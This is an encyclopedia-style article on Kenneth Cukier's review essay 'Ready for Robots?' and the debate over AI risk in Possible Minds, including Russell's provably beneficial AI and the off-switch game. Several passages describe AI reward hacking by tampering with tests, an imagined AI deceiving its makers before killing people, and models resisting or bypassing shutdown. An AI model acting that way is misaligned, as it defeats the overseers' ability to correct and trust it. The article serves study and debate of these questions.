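# Kenneth Cukier's "Ready for Robots?" and its account of AI's possible futures

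## The essay, the book it reviews and the ideas it assumes

"Ready for Robots? How to Think About the Future of AI" (2019) is a review essay on artificial intelligence by the journalist Kenneth Cukier. *Foreign Affairs*, an American magazine of international relations, published it online on 11 June 2019 and in print in the July/August issue, on pages 192 to 198. Cukier reviews a single book, *Possible Minds* (2019), an anthology of 25 essays that John Brockman edited for Penguin Press. He argues that fears of an out-of-control, superhuman machine rest on speculation as much as on science, and that engineers should respond to them by building in basic safeguards from the start. He thinks that how AI turns out will then depend on a few trade-offs that societies have to face openly, and that the book treats some of these poorly or leaves them out.

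Cukier wrote the essay for the anthology as a reporter on technology and policy, not as an engineer. He was then a senior editor at *The Economist*. With Viktor Mayer-Schönberger he had written *Big Data* (2013), a bestseller about what companies and governments can learn from very large collections of data. He had also co-written *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs* (2018), a report for the London policy institute Chatham House, with Cummings, Roff and two others.

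### Brockman's anthology and Norbert Wiener

Brockman is a literary agent for scientists and the founder of Edge.org, a website where they write for general readers. Kirkus Reviews remarked that people he asks for an essay are not inclined to refuse, given his standing as an agent. For *Possible Minds* he gave the contributors a common starting point, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1894–1964).

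Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had a Harvard doctorate before he was twenty. In 1948 he published *Cybernetics*, a surprise bestseller about control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures how far it is from its goal and uses the difference to correct itself, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. *The Human Use of Human Beings* was the popular version, with no mathematics and much more about society. According to *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*, a review of the anthology, Brockman asked his contributors how far the story of AI since then bears out or contradicts Wiener's concerns.

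The contributors include computer scientists such as Stuart Russell and Judea Pearl, physicists such as Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the geneticist George Church, the child psychologist Alison Gopnik, an art historian and the director of a London gallery. Not all of them admire Wiener. The physicist Seth Lloyd titled his chapter "Wrong, but More Relevant Than Ever". Penguin Random House (2020) advertised the book as a collision between people who fear AI, including Russell, Tegmark and the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, and people who take a very different view, including Dennett, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

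Cukier follows that line of conflict in his essay and names only ten of the book's 25 contributors. The fifteen he omits include Church, Gopnik, Brooks and both writers on art, so a reader who knows the book only from his review will think it is narrower in focus than it is.

### The naming of artificial intelligence

Cukier opens with the origin of the term "artificial intelligence". In 1955 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, with some colleagues, sought funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. As Cukier tells it, they put the new phrase in their grant proposal because they were reluctant to invite Wiener, a "pugnacious know-it-all" who would have made everyone's summer miserable. Avoiding his word, "cybernetics", made it easier to exclude him. Cukier adds that the workshop was for practitioners, while Wiener's work had become more philosophical. He thinks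 Hollywood and the press might have taken less interest if McCarthy and Minsky had chosen a blander name, such as "automaton studies".

The date and the document are right. According to Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*, the *Oxford English Dictionary* gives the proposal as the first use of the term and names its four authors as McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon.

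The motive for inventing the term is harder to establish. McCarthy's own account, in a review of the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, supports roughly half of Cukier's version. McCarthy wrote that "one of the reasons" was to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he did not want to choose between accepting Wiener as a guru and arguing with him. Wiener's personality was therefore a factor, but McCarthy was speaking only for himself, mentioned the technical disagreement first, and wrote nothing about a guest list. He wrote about Minsky only that Wiener had not influenced him, because Minsky did not agree with Wiener's ideas.

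Cukier's contrast between practitioners and a philosopher hides a serious technical disagreement. McCarthy recalled that the Dartmouth meeting was the first to publicly emphasize the idea that the key to AI was programming computers, not building special machines. He wrote that Wiener did not think in those terms.

McCarthy told the story again, without mentioning Wiener, in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). "I had to call it something," he said of the workshop. He also had a vague feeling that he had heard the phrase before, but he had never tracked it down. McCarthy had already used a name very like Cukier's example of a blander one. In the early 1950s, he said in the same interview, he and Shannon began collecting papers for a volume called *Automata Studies*. He had wanted papers on artificial intelligence but received only one or two, while several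 contributors kept to automata, which are abstract models of simple machines. This disappointment would be a natural reason to choose a bolder name, though McCarthy did not say that it was his.

The new name did not settle the question at once. A history of the field quoted in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* describes considerable disagreement at Dartmouth about what to call the subject, with cybernetics and automata studies among the candidates. All of McCarthy's testimony dates from decades after the event, and he may have remembered it as simpler than it was. On this evidence, avoiding Wiener was one motive of one of the authors, but Cukier presents it as the whole explanation.

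### Whether Wiener retreated from his warnings

Wiener matters to Cukier because he asked early what such machines might do to people. Cukier says Wiener worried about "Frankenstein monsters" of vacuum tubes that might turn on their creators, and quotes a line of his from 1950: "We must cease to kiss the whip that lashes us." Cukier adds, without giving a source, that Wiener later backed away from his most apocalyptic warnings.

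The best evidence for it is Wiener's revised edition of 1954. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his chapter of the anthology, Pinker calls the 1950 edition the darker of the two and quotes its warning of a "threatening new Fascism" that would depend on a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. The phrase came from a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, who reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in 1948. Dubarle imagined a computer that would gather facts about production, markets and public opinion and work out the most probable course of events, making the state the best-informed player in every contest with its citizens. In the 1954 edition Wiener still ends his chapter on such machines by saying that the hour is very late, but he omits the sentence about the whip that followed in 1950.

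Steve Heims, a historian who introduced a 1989 reprint of the later edition, regretted the loss of the earlier one's bluntness and found the revision more philosophical and less political. He connected this with the anti-Communist hearings of the time, which would have made a publisher cautious, and he thought that Wiener, busy with other projects, had paid little attention to the changes. The closing passages that Heims reprints from 1950 discuss American politics, including loyalty oaths for teachers, congressional committees and the FBI as a political censor. The 1954 edition drops most of this material, which softens the book but hardly changes its view of machines.

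Frankenstein is a poor fit for the book because Wiener's warnings are mostly about how people will use machines. Heims quotes the book's original purpose, which was partly to warn against the "purely selfish exploitation" of machines. In the 1954 text, Wiener writes that the governing machine is far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, and that the real danger is that some person or group will use it to control everyone else. He also gives one warning about the machines themselves, that a machine that can learn is in no way obliged to decide as its owners would have.

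This second worry grew. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture that *Science* printed six years later, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that a machine can do only what its makers put into it. After ten to twenty hours of practice and instruction, checkers programs could already beat the people who had written them. Machines also work faster than people can follow, so an operator may not understand what has gone wrong until it is too late to switch the machine off. Wiener warned that a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it, and that a machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. He concluded that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the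 machine" matches what they actually want.

In the same lecture, Wiener recalled the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who had imagined machines ruling mankind, and said that this catastrophe was coming "nearer and nearer" as machines improved. He returned to the ethical questions in his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). Cukier's remark is therefore fair to the tone of one revised edition but misleading about Wiener's last years. Wiener's later views are also the ones that matter to the current argument over whether advanced AI is dangerous. Russell, for instance, took the title of his chapter, "The Purpose Put into the Machine", from the 1960 lecture.

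### Hand-coded rules, learning from data and deep learning

Cukier explains the technical ideas behind his argument through the task of recognising a cat in a photograph. From the 1950s to the 1990s, most AI researchers wrote rules by hand. To make a computer recognise a cat, they tried to describe what a cat looks like, including its pointed ears and whiskers. This is hard because a cat may be curled up or facing away, and every exception needs another rule. The alternative, machine learning, is to feed the computer tens of thousands of pictures of cats and let it find the pattern itself. The computer then infers its answers from probabilities rather than deducing them from rules.

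The checkers programs that Wiener described show the difference on a small scale. In the simplest kind, a programmer assigns fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained or lost and their freedom to move. The program scores each possible move and plays the one with the highest score. A learning program periodically reviews the record of past games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to victory, and plays on with those instead of weights chosen by a programmer.

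Deep learning applies the same principle to a far larger set of weights. The system is a neural network, which consists of many simple units, or nodes, in connected layers. Each node multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results together and passes on a signal that depends on the total. In symbols, a node with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the w's are the weights, b is a constant that also changes in training, and f is a fixed function. In the usual form of training, the network looks at a picture with a known label and makes a guess. An algorithm measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After a great many pictures the guesses become good. In Cukier's description, early layers pick out edges, later ones shapes, and later ones still the spots on a surface. No programmer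 ever mentions whiskers.

Cukier notes that the basic technique dates from the 1950s but worked only in limited cases until computers became much faster and data much more plentiful. He also calls the statistical approach "anathema" to McCarthy and Minsky. That description fits McCarthy, who spent much of his career trying to use formal logic to give computers common sense. It fits the young Minsky less well, because McCarthy recalled in his Computer History Museum interview that Minsky had built a neural network at Harvard.

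### General and narrow AI

Cukier divides AI into two types. Narrow AI does one kind of task very well, such as recognising speech, driving a car or helping to read medical scans. He uses artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to mean systems that can think, plan and respond like a human and also have "superintelligence". He asks the reader to imagine Google with a mind, and maybe a will, of its own.

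The second definition conflates AGI with superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, while superintelligence means intelligence far beyond that of any human. A machine could reach AGI without superintelligence, and might still be useful or dangerous. Cukier writes that experts disagree on whether AGI is even possible, but his definition makes that question much harder to answer than it needs to be.

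He also associates a different fear with each type. AGI might evolve outside human control, whereas the designers of narrow AI might fail to specify exactly what they want. He soon blurs this division, because his main example of a badly specified goal is a general system that turns the whole earth into a paper clip factory. The language models that have spread since 2019 also fit the scheme badly, because a single system can write prose, translate and program, which makes it too broad to be narrow AI but still short of Cukier's all-knowing machine.

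### Three choices

Cukier ends his introduction, before any of these explanations, with the choices he thinks will decide how people live with intelligent machines. He presents each as a trade-off, in which more of one good means less of another. That is a claim about the technology as well as about politics, and it could turn out to be wrong if engineers found a way to have both goods at once.

The first trade-off is between caution and the speed of innovation. Inspections and licences may prevent accidents, but they also delay useful products, and someone has to decide which systems are risky enough to need them. Cukier considers that decision easy for a self-driving car but harder for a program that recommends videos.

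Next, Cukier describes a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, the degree to which people can find out why a system gave its answer. Anyone who reads a program can find its rule about whiskers, but a network's reasons are spread across all its weights. Wiener noticed the beginnings of this in 1960, when he wrote that programming of this kind leaves the designer without an understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. Cukier believes that the systems that are hardest to explain also perform best, so requiring reasons may mean getting fewer correct answers.

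The last choice is between privacy and performance. AI systems tend to improve with more data, and much of the most useful data is personal. A law that keeps medical records out of an AI system protects the people in those records, but it may make diagnoses less accurate for future patients.

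## The dispute over whether advanced AI is dangerous

Cukier writes that the success of deep learning has revived Wiener's fears and that the biggest debates in AI now concern safety. He first cites Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, who fretted about the danger, and Elon Musk, who in 2014 described AI as "summoning the demon". He writes that three of Brockman's contributors, Russell, Tegmark and Tallinn, see AI as a serious threat that needs immediate attention. He reports what Tegmark and Tallinn conclude but not why, so the essay's arguments for alarm come from Russell and the computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis.

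Cukier sees no inherent reason why an AGI would share human values. Hillis writes that people might seem "minor annoyances, like ants at a picnic" to a system without those values. The harm would come from indifference, much as picnickers brush ants off a blanket without hating them. Hillis adds that the internet and other very complex machines are already too complicated for any one person to understand in detail, and that people may be unable to grasp how they will behave as a whole.

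### The King Midas problem and the paper-clip machine

Russell worries more specifically that a machine may do great harm by carrying out its instructions. He calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat or drink. In *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, he described to Conn (2016) a robot that "has some objective and pursues it brilliantly", with disastrous results because the objective was wrong.

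Cukier gives the example of a paper-clip machine. Someone asks an AGI for paper clips but forgets to say how many. The system takes the request literally, so it always treats more clips as better. Nobody mentioned food, forests or people, so it gives them no weight when choosing what to do. It turns the earth into a paper clip factory, then colonizes other planets to mine more ore. It doesn't need to be conscious or hate anyone to do any of this.

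Ability matters so much in this story because the machine picks whichever available action produces the most paper clips. A weak machine can choose only among modest actions, and making more clips in these ways often benefits people too, because offices need paper clips. But people also care about a great many other things, and a very powerful machine can take actions that produce an enormous number of clips with catastrophic results for people. It will pick those actions because they produce the most clips.

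Cukier calls the example ludicrous and complains that people discuss it seriously, but he does not say where it comes from. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published it in his 2003 paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) made it famous.

The paper-clip example also contradicts Cukier's own classification of the fears, which links badly specified goals to narrow AI. He notes in parentheses that a narrow system told to make paper clips could do only that, so the catastrophe would require a general system. Two household examples from Conn show how people's failure to specify what they want becomes more dangerous as machines become more capable. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner with no goals, will smear a kitten's mess across the living room because it only follows a procedure. A much more capable domestic robot might cook the cat if asked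 for a high-protein dinner when there is no meat in the house.

### Ng's and Pinker's grounds for doubt

For the other side, Cukier first quotes someone outside the book, the Stanford AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about AGI to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars". Ng made the remark in March 2015 at a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia, when he was chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu. Cukier quoted it four years later. The comparison is about timing, because people would have to reach and settle Mars before they could overcrowd it. Ng thinks researchers should be making AI work instead of devising ways to stunt it.

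Conn quotes Russell and a co-author, who answered this kind of confidence in 2016 with an example from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Lord Rutherford dismissed the prospect of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that a breakthrough may come soon after an expert dismisses the prospect, though one anecdote cannot show that Ng was wrong.

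Cukier says that Pinker "goes a step further" than Ng, but Pinker's argument is of a different kind. Pinker calls the bleak scenarios "self-refuting" because they assume that people would be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but idiotic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also assume that the AI would be brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains but so dim that it caused havoc through elementary misunderstandings. Pinker's argument, if correct, holds at any date, whereas Ng's weakens as AI improves.

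Neither of them predicts a utopia instead of the catastrophe. Pinker describes AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop in small steps, test before use and keep adjusting for safety. The dispute in Cukier's essay is therefore about whether the danger is exceptional or ordinary, and hardly anyone in it predicts a utopia.

Cukier also applies Pinker's term "self-refuting" more broadly than Pinker does, to dire concerns about AGI in general. In the chapter, Pinker discusses two fears separately and uses the term only for the fear that a machine will misread its goals. Pinker's examples include a system that floods a town while keeping the water behind a dam at the right level, and one that maximizes happiness by putting everyone on a dopamine drip.

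The older fear is that machines will want to dominate people, and Pinker answers it by distinguishing intelligence from motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and says being smart "is not the same as wanting something". Humans want to beat their rivals and accumulate resources because natural selection is a competition, but an engineered mind need not want the same. He adds that knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world, which takes time however fast the processor runs. An AI that did seek power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people built its chips, power supply and robots. He also advises against building a malevolent computer that nobody can switch off.

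In Hillis's picnic, an AGI with aims of its own could understand people perfectly and still brush them aside, so an argument about elementary misunderstandings does not apply. Pinker would have to reply to Hillis that nobody has given a good reason why the machine should have such aims.

### Whether a clever machine would do what people meant

Pinker holds that interpreting what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, so a superintelligent machine would not make Midas's mistake. Russell answered this argument, which Brooks had also made, in *Human Compatible* (2019), excerpted in *IEEE Spectrum* that October. He distinguishes understanding an instruction from being motivated to follow its spirit. A machine may understand that its plan will cause people trouble and still not count that against the plan, because nobody made avoiding the trouble part of its goal, just as a salesman on commission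 may understand that a customer does not need the extended warranty and still try to sell it.

This reply is hard for Pinker to answer because he has already accepted its main premise. He insists that goals are separate from intelligence when he argues against the fear that machines will seek domination. If so, a machine may be intelligent enough to understand what its owner meant, but its intelligence cannot make it care. His distinction makes a power-hungry machine seem less likely, but it also makes it less certain that a machine will be obliging.

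Some readers think Pinker has also missed a step in his argument about domination. Commenters on the Alignment Forum, in *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling*, regretted that he showed no familiarity with instrumental convergence. This is the idea that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as resources and not being switched off. A paper-clip machine will make more clips if it has more factories and nobody stops it, even though it has no desire for power. One commenter suggested that Pinker had also not read about the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. That criticism is less fair, because his own chapter comes close to stating the thesis.

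Pinker gave most of his answer in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the physicist David Deutsch hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker. He argued that engineers build safety into a product rather than adding it once the product works. Cars have brakes and a steering wheel because a car is supposed to go where its driver wants, and nobody added them as a safety measure. In the same way, an AI that ignored what its users meant would be a bad AI, and its makers would notice long before they trusted it with anything important. Pinker would therefore say that the motivation comes from ordinary engineering, even if it does not come from intelligence.

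This makes safety depend more on testing and on the good sense of the people who do it. Walker objected that the danger may come from the most reckless developer, and that a race between companies rewards whoever cuts corners. Pinker replied that a sophisticated system needs a large network of people working under the normal constraints of companies and institutions, so a teenager in a basement is unlikely to outdo them all. He admitted that "we don't know the answer" to malevolent actors, such as someone who uses AI to engineer a virus. His reply addresses the teenager better than it addresses the race, where the reckless developer might be a large company.

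Careful testing can also fail. *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes a scenario in which a superintelligent AI waits until its makers believe they have solved the problem of its goals, then kills almost everyone in 2030. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with this passage as an example of what he doubts. The scenario is only a story, but nobody in it is idiotic in the way Pinker's argument requires, because the AI gives its makers good reason to think it is safe.

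### What has happened since 2019

Real systems have begun to supply evidence, though of failures far less serious than a seizure of power. Developers have caught models gaming their grading on training tasks, for example by tampering with the tests for their code instead of fixing the code. Russell's reply would lead us to expect this kind of failure. Some of these models wrote in their reasoning that they were taking a shortcut, so they had not misunderstood the task.

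Some developments favor Pinker's view. Today's language models usually work out what a person means from a short, careless request, so the literal-minded genie of the Midas story describes them poorly. For example, a current model asked for a high-protein dinner will not suggest cooking a pet cat. The remaining worry is mostly about AI's motivation.

Both men relied on descriptions of AI that are now out of date. Cukier wrote that systems were rudimentary and had "only just begun to recognize faces and decipher speech". Pinker called each one an "idiot savant", good only at well-defined tasks that need no stepwise or abstract reasoning. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2026) went through Pinker's later doubts one by one. In 2022, when GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing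 in this way. In 2023 he doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Pinker has conceded part of this. In September 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen, in *Steven Pinker on Coordination, Common Knowledge, and the Retreat of Liberal Enlightenment*, that language models are "capable of more than I would have guessed". He thought they still work very differently from a brain, because they make things up and need the equivalent of 30,000 years of listening, whereas a child can speak at two. He may well be right, but a machine can be dangerous without thinking like a person.

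Recent warnings are stronger and expect the danger sooner. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about AI. The institute argues that progress will not stop at the human level, that superintelligent systems will very probably pursue goals, and that with present methods these will be the wrong goals. It expects human extinction if anyone builds such a system with anything like today's understanding. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

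Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has also long warned of an AI takeover. His worry resembles the King Midas problem, because training rewards models for scoring well, which is not the same as helping people.

Ng has not changed his view. On 17 September 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng also regards the warnings as a public relations wave meant to shape regulation, as he had told a US Senate forum in 2023. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answered such charges with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The survey is good evidence that the worry is sincere but weaker evidence that it is correct,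 because researchers can share a mistake.

The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) makes a newer version of Ng's argument about timing in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He grants that language models are useful, but says that nobody knows how to get from them to superintelligence, and that making them larger will not be nearly enough. The companies reply that their models will help to design better ones, which Newport considers a futurist's idea from the 1960s. His confidence about what larger models cannot do looks risky given how AI has improved since 2019, but he is right that nobody has yet shown how to get all the way to superintelligence.

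Pinker's position is now more qualified than Cukier's summary of it. Alexander challenged him to a public debate in September 2026, and he declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", including the paper-clip machine. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical verdict on the exchange, observed that both men think AI is dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose a ban. They still disagree widely about the odds. Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three, while Pinker, as quoted by Robbins, dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points". Pinker gets some support from the varying estimates of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who takes the danger seriously. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton as putting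 the chance at 10% within twenty years and also at more than 50% with no deadline.

### Cukier's case for modest safeguards

Cukier sides mostly with the doubters. He writes that the fear of an out-of-control AGI "depends on speculation as much as science", and that it would be misguided to commit substantial resources to preventing such an AGI. He agrees with Pinker that the prophets of doom ignore norms, laws and institutions. He is more convinced by those who take these into account and argue for basic safeguards, rigorously applied.

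Being "speculative" does not make a concern "misguided." A 2018 blog post, *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, had already raised this objection to Pinker. Whether AI safety deserves money depends on whether the risk is serious, and many failed prophecies about other things cannot settle that. Even a small probability of disaster would justify spending a modest sum, because the probability is multiplied by the size of the disaster. By this reasoning, a one-in-a-thousand chance of eight billion deaths weighs as much as eight million certain deaths.

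Deutsch distrusts this arithmetic. He told Walker that once a person names any probability above zero, the other side can say it is far too high a chance of civilization ending and demand action at any cost. He thinks the number describes only what is in somebody's head. Pinker was more willing to put figures on beliefs, but said that in cases of "spectacular ignorance" doing so may amount to picking numbers at random. Deutsch's objection is a good one against unlimited demands, but it has much less force against a modest research budget, and Cukier does not say what counts as "substantial."

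Cukier's best argument is a comparison with the internet. The engineers who created it overlooked the need for strong security in its basic protocols, and that weakness is now a major vulnerability. Cukier wants AI designers to bake safety in from the start, not "sprinkle it on top later". The comparison has held up. In September 2026, *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman 2026) used an OpenAI agent's breach of a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance program, to argue that the real danger from AI is mundane and that AI companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes it worse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a larger danger online. In an essay that Franzen describes, he warned that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

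The comparison also conflicts with the views of others on Cukier's side of the dispute. If safety has to come before the design is fixed, somebody has to work on it while the danger still looks remote, and Ng considered that work premature. Deutsch would object that nobody can do it, because an AGI safety researcher today is like a starship safety researcher who does not know what technology a starship will use.

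Pinker expects the real safety problems to become apparent only as people build particular systems and see the harm they do. He points out that industrial, domestic and transport deaths have fallen by more than 95% since the first half of the twentieth century, largely because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. That method works only if people survive the accidents and can correct the causes, and Russell objects that a mistake with a machine more intelligent than its makers may be irreversible. Cukier's middle course therefore needs safeguards that engineers can build in before anyone knows what an AGI will look like, and for these he turns to Russell and Dennett.

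## The safeguards proposed by Russell and Dennett

Russell proposes changing the objectives that engineers give machines, and Dennett proposes changing who may operate them. Cukier gives each proposal one paragraph, which leaves no room for the reasoning behind it or objections to it.

### Provably beneficial AI

Engineers usually design an AI system to pursue a given objective as well as it can. Russell blames this habit for the King Midas problem, since nobody can write down everything people care about. He calls his alternative "provably beneficial AI" because he wants a mathematical proof that people can expect to be better off with the machine. In his 2019 lecture slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, he sets out three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It is uncertain at first what those preferences are. It learns about them from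 what people do.

Cukier gives the example of an AI that manages a city's power grid. He says it would look for ways to lower consumption "instead of, say, wiping out humans to save on electricity bills", but he does not explain why uncertainty would have this effect.

If the city asks the system to cut power consumption and the system treats that as its fixed objective, it could pursue it by reducing the number of people in the city. Russell's machine would treat the request as evidence that people value lower consumption, other things being equal. It has much less evidence about how much they value a heated hospital, so it does best to leave the heating alone. In the slides, Russell makes this argument about a robot sent to fetch coffee, whose uncertainty about the rest of the world does no harm as long as it leaves the rest unchanged. Leaving things unchanged is usually a good policy because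 people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves.

Cukier describes a machine with a "clear main purpose" that is also uncertain about people's objectives. Russell's principles give the machine no purpose separate from those objectives. Managing the grid matters only because people want it managed, so the machine has no reason to continue once they want something else.

People may act differently when they know that a machine is learning from their behavior. Russell illustrates this with a woman who values a paper clip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents, which her robot does not know. She makes two paper clips, two staples or one of each, and then the robot makes 90 paper clips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Two staples are worth the most to her immediately, at $1.02, but the robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one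 of each, the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. She does better by teaching the robot than by making what she likes best. Researchers call this an assistance game, in which human and machine share a payoff but only the human knows what it is.

### The off-switch calculation

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off. As Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." He and three co-authors modeled the problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the model, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose it and wait for a human, who either allows the action or switches the robot off.

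Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. The human knows which it is, but the robot does not. The robot's options have these expected values:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Letting the human decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best to wait, because the human will stop the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. It needs no special rule of obedience. In general, if U is the value of the action to the human, the robot gains

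E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

by waiting instead of taking the better of its other two options. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could turn out either good or bad.

The result assumes that the human judges well. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 14e, which is still better than switching off unless she is wrong more than about 43% of the time. This robot can tolerate so much error because it assigns a low expected value to its own plan.

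A more confident robot tolerates far less error in a human's answers. Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. Since asking adds only half a point, Rob should book without asking if the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%. An answer might mislead because Rob mishears Alice, or because she is lying or deceiving herself.

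The robot also has to remain uncertain whether its action is good. If it is sure, the human's decision cannot help it and her mistakes can only do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot is sometimes right to disregard the human. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not give its passenger an off switch. But engineers cannot simply make a robot as uncertain as possible to keep it safe, because it would then be too unsure of what people want to be much use to them.

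### Objections to the off-switch result

Neth's main objection is that the approach brings back the difficulty it was meant to avoid. Russell wanted to spare engineers from having to write down human preferences correctly. But if people sometimes give misleading answers, whether a machine defers to them depends on its initial beliefs about their preferences, and those are presumably just as hard to get right. A machine that is confident enough in a plan to stop climate change might carry it out without asking, even though the plan would turn the sky permanently orange.

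Programming mistakes cause a similar problem. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, modeled a robot with a 10% chance of a wrong sign in the formula it uses to score outcomes. The faulty robot ignores an order to shut down because its formula rates continuing as best, whatever the human prefers. Carey would rather rely on one small, carefully checked piece of code that enforces shutdown than on every part of the robot's beliefs being correct. That code can still fail if the robot finds a way to avoid situations in which the shutdown switch works.

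*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell himself co-wrote, revealed another gap by showing that a machine may do best to bypass even a perfectly rational human if it has information that she lacks. In the paper's example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her operating system is old or new, and only the assistant knows which of the two the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Suitable code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a loss of 5, while old code fails on the new one, for a loss of 1.

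If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve whenever she has the new system, which has an average value of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, so she is better off when it sometimes decides without her. It could safely leave every decision to her if it could tell her everything it had observed, but this will get harder as AIs know more things that people don't.

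The most discussed objection is that a machine may stop deferring to people once it has finished learning about their preferences. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to Russell's center at Berkeley. According to *Problem of fully updated deference*, a machine that is uncertain about human preferences would do better to study people until it has learned all it can than to let them switch it off. After that, it has no further reason to defer. If its way of learning was flawed, it will pursue the wrong goal as persistently as a machine that started with it. The 2022 post gives the example of an AI that fills the universe with paper clips in humanity's favorite color. A machine that foresees this may resist shutdown even while it is still learning.

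*Updated Deference Is Not a Strong Argument Against the Utility Uncertainty Approach to Alignment* disputes the force of this objection but allows that the approach may have other difficulties. Paul Christiano, commenting on that post, identified the point of disagreement. Uncertainty does not keep a machine correctable once it has all the evidence, so engineers still need a method of learning values that gets the right answer in the end. Many researchers think such a method is very hard to find, and they had hoped a working off switch would make it unnecessary. The critics seem right on this point, because Russell's result helps while the machine is still learning, but afterwards safety depends on whether it learned the right thing.

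### Research on assistance games in 2025 and 2026

Russell still defends the idea. Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a lecture Russell gave in Oxford in February 2025, in which he left open whether a machine should serve the preferences of its designer, its user or everybody, and whether to include those of future generations. He also didn't settle what a machine should do about preferences that someone else has manipulated.

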